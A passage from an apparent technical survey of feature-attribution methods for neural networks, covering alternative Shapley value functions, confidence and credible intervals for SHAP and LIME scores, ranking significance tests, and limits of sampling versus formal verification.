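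### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function for these problems and keep Shapley's formula. They propose several replacements, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts one modelled on the voting games that Shapley and Shubik studied in 1954. In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 if it doesn't. The counterpart for a classifier is

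v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient subset, and 0 otherwise

With this rule, a feature contributes only when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its value is 0. A relevant feature does it at least once, and adding it never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its value is positive. In the four-feature example, x1 now gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. For the input (1, 1, 1) in the table above, the values become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so x1 no longer gets 0.

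These values agree with relevance, but they have the same limits as sufficient subsets. They don't measure the direction or size of a feature's effect, so both features get 1/2 with the earlier margin 10·d1 + 2·d2 − 1. They also depend on the perturbation set. In the toy network, d2 gets 1 if the features range over [−2, 2] and 0 if they range over [−1, 1].

The new values can also take longer to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that Shapley values based on any value function that respects relevance would be hard to compute, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. If a value of 0 always meant that a feature was irrelevant, computing the values would also decide relevance, which is NP-complete for those circuits. But Létoffé and colleagues identify some families of classifiers for which the new values are tractable.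 They also suggest a simple change to the SHAP software that removes some of the known problems and hardly affects its speed.

For neural networks, computing each v(S) would require a verification query of the kind that VeriX answers, but branches could still reduce the number of queries. If a branch's included features are already sufficient, v is 1 for every combination in the branch. If the features it doesn't exclude are together insufficient, v is 0 for every combination. Two queries could therefore determine v throughout some very large branches. Boetius and colleagues list other value functions as future work.

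## Confidence intervals around attribution scores

VeriSHAP's bounds on Shapley values are certain, but computing them can take minutes even for a small network, so most users estimate attributions from random samples. A confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Interpreting that percentage for an attribution score requires specifying what varies between repetitions and which value counts as true.

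### What varies between repetitions

| What varies | Value the interval should contain |
|---|---|
| The feature combinations or perturbations the program samples | The score the method would give with unlimited samples |
| The background rows that supply values for absent features | The score for the whole population the rows come from |
| The trained network | The average score over training runs |
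| The explanation method | None |

A confidence interval that accounts for one source of variation can leave out others completely. Suppose we explain the toy network's margin at (0, 0), replacing absent features with values from background rows drawn uniformly from the original perturbation set. The margin is d2 − 1.5 throughout that set, so the Shapley value of d2 is minus the average of d2 over the rows. For the whole set, this value is 0. With 100 random rows, it typically differs from 0 by about 0.06 and is within about 0.11 of 0 in 95% of cases. A program can evaluate all four combinations of present and absent features, so for one set of 100 rows it might report 0.08 with no error from sampling combinations. The interval 0.08 ± 0 is correct for those rows but excludes the population value of 0.

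Users choose an attribution method rather than drawing one at random. With exact calculations, EVA gives d2 a score of 1, while the Shapley value of d2, with absent features taken from (1, 1), is −1. These scores measure different quantities, so an interval that spanned both would have no true value to contain. A user who can't choose between the methods should report both scores and say what each one measures.

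### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. It samples combinations of features, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula in which every present feature adds its own score. If it used every combination, with suitable weights and with the scores forced to sum to the right total, the fitted scores would be exactly the Shapley values. Scores fitted to only a sample of combinations contain an error, and the original program did not estimate the size of this error.

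Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show how to estimate it. They first analyse a variant of the method. Part of the regression depends only on how often features appear together and not on the network, so the variant computes that part exactly and samples the rest. Its estimates equal the Shapley values on average. Each one is also a linear function of an average over n independent draws, so for large n its error is roughly normal and a 95% interval is

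estimate ± 1.96·s/√n

where s is the standard deviation for a single draw, which the program calculates from the same samples.

The original method is harder to analyse because both parts of its regression are random. Covert and Lee suggest computing several estimates from small batches of m samples, measuring how much they vary, and scaling the result:

covariance with n samples ≈ (m/n) × covariance with m samples

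This assumes that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n. They observed this in experiments but could not prove it.

The less tractable original is still the better choice, and the toy network shows why. With absent features taken from (1, 1), the exact values for d1 and d2 are 0 and −1. The two combinations to sample are d1 alone and d2 alone. The original regression gives the exact values once it has sampled both, in any proportion, because the features don't interact in the margin. If a share p of the samples has only d1 present, the variant's estimates are 1 − 2p for d1 and 2p − 2 for d2. With 100 samples, p typically differs from 0.5 by 0.05, which gives each score a 95% interval of about ±0.2. On four tabular datasets, the variant needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy.

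Covert and Lee also sped up both versions by pairing each sampled combination with its complement, in which present and absent features swap places. In the toy example, this makes p exactly 0.5, so even the variant has no error. In their experiments, pairing made the original method about nine times faster on average.

Their program can stop sampling when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This rule is sensible for estimating the overall pattern of scores, but two features whose scores differ by less than 1% of that gap may still be ranked in the wrong order.

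These intervals treat the background rows as fixed. For two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, Covert and Lee draw a random data point along with each combination, so one interval reflects both choices. The same approach could include the choice of background rows in the interval for a single prediction.

### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, start from assumed probabilities for the scores and update them as the network's outputs come in. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, use the model

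output = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d·z_d + error

where z_i shows whether feature i is present and φ_i is its score. The error is normal with variance σ²/π(z). In BayesLIME, the weight π(z) is larger for perturbations closer to the original input. After the update, the most likely scores are the same as the ones from the ordinary weighted regression, and their covariance is σ²V with

V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

Here Z has one row per perturbation, Π has the weights on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The result is a 95% credible interval, which contains the score with 95% probability if the model and starting assumptions are right.

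The same formulas predict how many more runs of the network a user needs:

further runs = 4s² / ( π̄·(W/1.96)² ) − S

S is the number of runs so far, s² measures the weighted squared error of the fit, and π̄ is the average weight. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in this formula it is half the width. With s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 615 runs in total and one of ±0.025 takes about 2,460. The number of runs needed varies a lot between inputs. For images of the digit 4, estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 runs at the loosest setting and reached 20,000 at stricter ones.

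Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep this model but choose the perturbations differently. From a pool of random candidates, their method, EAGLE, picks those with the largest value of

π(z)·zᵀVz

EAGLE uses perturbations close to the input that test directions in which the scores are still uncertain. Its five highest-ranked features were more consistent from run to run than BayesLIME's on all six datasets. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 runs to shrink V as much as BayesLIME did with 500.

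A small V is weak evidence that a program has gathered much information about the network, because V depends on the perturbations and their weights but not on the network's outputs. EAGLE's selection rule also ignores the outputs, so with the same candidates it would choose the same perturbations, and produce the same V, for any network. The outputs do affect the final intervals through σ², but the efficiency comparison uses V alone. Chugh and colleagues report that a stronger starting assumption improved their efficiency measure on all four tabular datasets, although such an assumption adds no information about the network.

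They also prove how many runs are enough for a given accuracy, but the proof assumes that the outputs follow a linear formula plus independent random noise. A neural network's output is usually neither linear nor random.

### How often the intervals are right

Slack and colleagues tested their 95% intervals on two tabular datasets, four classes of photograph and seven digits. They computed each interval from 100 perturbations and counted how often the intervals contained the "true" score. The share ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. At 87.9%, the intervals missed the score more than twice as often as the intended 5%. The weights may be partly responsible, since the formula for V counts a perturbation with twice the weight as twice as much evidence, even though each perturbation is only one run of the network.

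The "true" scores in this test came from the same regression with 10,000 perturbations. The images had 20 segments each, so 10,000 perturbations cover less than 1% of the 2^20 possible combinations. The test therefore shows that an interval from 100 perturbations usually contains the score from 10,000, but it does not compare the intervals with exact Shapley values.

The main experiments in *Improving KernelSHAP* measure how fast the estimates converge and how well the program predicts the number of samples it needs. Chugh and colleagues measure consistency and efficiency. Neither set of results shows how often an interval contains the exact value, so the most direct test of the intervals still seems to be missing.

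Confidence intervals for attribution scores could be tested on small networks, where full enumeration or VeriSHAP can supply the true values. Out of 200 inputs, correct 95% intervals should contain the true value for about 190, give or take 6. Verified bounds could replace exact values in most cases. An interval that contains the whole verified range counts as a success, one entirely outside it counts as a failure, and only partial overlaps remain undecided.

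### Testing the order of features

Many users care less about the scores than about which feature comes first. A standard test divides the difference between two scores by the standard error of that difference:

z = (φ_i − φ_j) / se(φ_i − φ_j)

If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the order is significant at the 5% level. The standard error must account for correlated errors, because Shapley values sum to a fixed total and overestimating one feature's value means underestimating others. In the toy example with 100 unpaired samples, the two errors are equal and opposite, so the difference has a standard error of 0.2. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.14.

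*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) applies significance tests to SHAP and LIME rankings for neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. One procedure counts how many of the top ranks are stable, and another tests the set of top five features. In one set of results at the 5% level, the procedure could not verify even the highest-ranked feature on more than a quarter of the inputs.

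The paper checks for errors by comparing verified rankings with the most common ranking over repeated runs, which should be correct if the estimator is right on average. This check is stronger than the one for BayesLIME, but it tests the ranking, not the scores. Runs that verify no ranks count as error-free, so a low error rate is informative only alongside the number of ranks verified.

### When a linear fit finds nothing

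Suppose x1 and x2 are each −1 or 1 at random and the output is x1·x2. The two features together determine the output, but either one alone gives no information about it. The coefficient of x1 in the best linear fit is the average of x1 times the output, which is the average of x2, or 0. The coefficient of x2 is 0 for the same reason. With n perturbations, the 95% interval for each is typically about

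0 ± 1.96/√n

or ±0.2 for 100 perturbations and ±0.02 for 10,000. More sampling makes the user more confident that neither feature matters.

The interval is correct for the linear fit. Slack and colleagues prove that, with unlimited perturbations, the uncertainty in the scores falls to zero while the error term retains whatever the linear model doesn't explain. They say the estimates converge to the "true feature importance scores", but in this example both of those scores are zero. The variance of the error term stays at 1, the full variance of the output, which shows that the linear model explains none of it, but a user who looks only at the intervals around the scores won't see this.

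Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, prove that a feature can have a large average SHAP value and a linear coefficient of zero. Their example is

a·(x1² − average of x1²) + c·x2

where x1 is distributed symmetrically around 0. The first term depends on how far x1 is from 0 but not on the direction, so a straight line through it is flat. Their method reports each feature's SHAP importance next to its linear coefficient and an interval. It also reports the share of the output's variation that the linear fit explains. For the product of two signs that share is zero, so a reader would know to ignore the coefficients. A share of 80% is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show which features account for the rest.

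Shapley values do better on the product. At the input (1, 1), with absent features set at random, the expected output is 0 until both features are known, when it becomes 1, so each feature gets 1/2. KernelSHAP also fits a linear formula, but it gives these values because it constrains the scores to sum to 1.

### What a sampled maximum can establish

The formula for KernelSHAP's intervals works because its estimates depend on averages. Other scores depend on extremes, such as the sampled version of EVA, which subtracts one sampled maximum from another. After n random draws from a perturbation set, one can say with 95% confidence that the share of the set above the highest sampled value is at most

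1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 draws, this bound is about 0.1%. It holds for any network and any number of features, but it limits only how much of the set lies above the sampled maximum, not how high the margin rises there.

Consider a box with 100 features, each ranging over [−1, 1], and the margin

min(d1, d2, …, d100) − 0.01

The class changes only if every feature is above 0.01, which is true in one corner that fills less than 2^−100 of the box. The margin reaches 0.99 there. The highest margin among 3,000 random draws would typically be about −0.85, below the original input's −0.01. Random sampling would need more than 10^30 draws to have a good chance of hitting the corner.

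Resampling doesn't help bound the margin's maximum over the box. The bootstrap, a common way to get intervals without a formula, draws repeatedly from the existing samples, so it never produces a value above the highest one already found. If there were a limit on how fast the margin can change, samples could give an upper bound on it, but only if every point in the box were close to a sample. That would take too many samples, since cutting each of the box's 100 sides in half already creates 2^100 cells.

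Sampling can directly support a claim about a share of inputs, such as the precision of an anchor, but not a claim that no permitted change alters the prediction.

### 144 intervals on one heatmap

EVA scores 144 cells per image. If each score had its own correct 95% interval, about 7 of the 144 intervals (5%) would miss their true values on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 144 contained their true values would be 0.95^144, or about 0.06%.

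The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the intervals, which raises the confidence level of each to about 99.97%. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.58, so the intervals become 83% wider, and keeping the original width requires more than three times as many samples. Comparing all 10,296 pairs of cells raises the multiplier to about 4.57, and keeping the original width then requires more than five times as many samples.

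Picking out the cell with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose that no cell matters, so all 144 true scores are zero, and that the errors are independent. If each cell gets its own 95% interval, the interval for the highest estimate will lie entirely above zero about 97% of the time. A user who reads only that interval will almost always wrongly conclude that the cell matters.

Kim and colleagues' intervals have a related weakness. Their method selects the features with the highest SHAP importance, then computes the intervals as if the selection were fixed in advance. They state this limitation and call the intervals "nominal".

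### Adding data to a fixed tree

The intervals so far treat the trained model as fixed. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, ask how far a Shapley value could move if the training data included a few more examples. Their method applies to decision trees and random forests, not to neural networks. It keeps each tree's splits fixed and changes only the probabilities at the leaves, where the tree gives its answer.

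If n of the N training examples at a leaf belong to the class in question, the leaf gives a probability of n/N. After adding m examples of unknown class, it could be anywhere from

n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m)

The user chooses a total number of extra examples, and the program finds the allocations among the leaves that raise and lower the Shapley value the most. This search is manageable because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities.

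Suppose a tree has one split, with 30 of 50 examples in the class at one leaf and 10 of 30 at the other. If the input reaches the first leaf and the background rows divide equally between the two, the feature's Shapley value is half the difference between the leaf probabilities, or about 0.133. Adding two examples can change the value to between about 0.113 and 0.144. Both extremes occur when the two examples go to the smaller leaf, the low one if both are in the class and the high one if neither is.

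This range is more like a verifier's bound, since it covers every way of placing and labelling the two extra examples. It is not a confidence interval, because it has no probability attached. It doesn't cover full retraining, which could also change the splits.

### Retraining with correlated features

Two features are collinear if they are strongly correlated, and a model trained on such data may rely on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete. They give each word a narrower meaning than usual:

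- Faithful: the ranking puts features in the same order as a given model's attribution scores.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem's one premise, the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking puts one of the two first, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it contradicts one model's scores.

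This proof is valid, and it applies to exact Shapley values as much as to estimates. But it nearly restates its premise, because a single ranking obviously can't match two models that disagree. It also leaves open whether the scores describe how the model works.

The less obvious claim is that collinearity makes models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue for it by assuming that the data and the training procedure treat the two features symmetrically, so that each feature is equally likely to rank above the other. Their argument also requires exact ties to have probability zero, which they admit they prove only informally. This requirement fits poorly with their own idealised account of boosted trees, in which two features from a group of m tie with probability (m − 2)/m. The core theorem does not depend on either result.

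"When features are collinear" is too broad a summary of the theorem, because real correlated features are rarely interchangeable. If an outcome is 3·x1 + x2 plus noise and the correlation between the features is 0.8, a linear regression with enough data gives x1 the larger coefficient almost every time, so the theorem's premise fails in practice and the ranking is stable.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the premises, but not that real models satisfy those premises. Their numerical predictions are much less reliable. For boosted trees with a feature correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that one feature gets 5.26 times the score of another in its group. In their experiments, the corresponding ratio, measured by how often the trees used each feature, was between 1.3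 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

They also misreport Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem as a proof that completeness (scores that sum to the output) and linearity "cannot coexist", although Shapley values have both properties.

The researchers' own survey found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The machine-checked proofs don't support this figure, so it is provisional until others replicate it. The short theorem is safe to use wherever retraining a model has changed the order of two features.

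Their remedy, called DASH, trains M models and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values. Features that the data treat alike then get similar averages, which the user reports as a tie. To separate two features whose average scores differ by Δ, when the difference varies between models with standard deviation σ, they recommend at least

M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough, and if it is a tenth of σ, the number is 271.

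A confidence interval around an attribution score averaged over training runs may not contain the score of any actual model. Suppose the inputs d1 and d2 are always equal in the training data, and each training run produces a network that uses only one of them, giving it a score of 1 and the other 0. If 50 of 100 networks use d1, its average score is 0.5 with a 95% interval of about ±0.1, and no network's score for d1 lies in that interval. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models tends to learn, and someone refused a loan by a particular network needs an explanation of that network.

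### What an interval for faithfulness would require

None of these intervals measures how faithful an explanation is. Slack and colleagues measure an explanation's quality by the error term of their regression, and they tested this measure on 31 people. They used it to choose explanations of digit images, covered the pixels that the explanations marked as most important, and asked people to name the digit. People were wrong 30.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% for LIME explanations chosen by an ordinary measure of fit. The result suggests that the marked pixels matter to human readers, but not that the network uses them.

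Researchers could easily compute a confidence interval for a metric such as μFidelity by resampling pixel groups and images, but an interval for faithfulness would require them to agree on what quantity to estimate. The functional, predictive and mechanistic senses of the word refer to different quantities. For the mechanistic sense, the data would have to come from interventions inside the network rather than more samples of the output, because any interval computed from class probabilities is the same for the toy network and the simpler one without units a and b.

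### Joining proofs with samples

Verified bounds and statistical intervals have complementary weaknesses, and in some cases they are easy to combine. VeriSHAP can bound a Shapley value for one background row at a time. If a user draws rows at random and averages the bounds, the value for the whole population lies, with 95% confidence, between

average lower bound − e and average upper bound + e

where e allows for the random choice of rows. If the average bounds are 0.10 and 0.14 and e is 0.03, the interval is 0.07 to 0.17. More verification brings the two averages closer together, and more rows reduce e.

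A similar division works for a perturbation set. Suppose a verifier proves that the prediction cannot change in 90% of the set by volume and runs out of time on the rest. If 300 random draws from the remaining part find no change, then with 95% confidence the prediction changes in at most 1% of that part, or 0.1% of the whole set. Sampling the whole set would take 3,000 draws to establish the same bound. But this bound again measures only volume, so sampling could still miss the change of class in one corner of a 100-dimensional box.

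Both calculations work because the proof and the sampling deal with separate parts of the problem, and the final statement accounts for both. Combining them inside a network is much harder. EVA's ImageNet version feeds sampled ranges for one layer into the verifier as if they were proven. To attach a valid confidence level to the result, a method would need to bound how often later inputs fall outside those ranges, and by how much. Random draws alone cannot establish the second bound.
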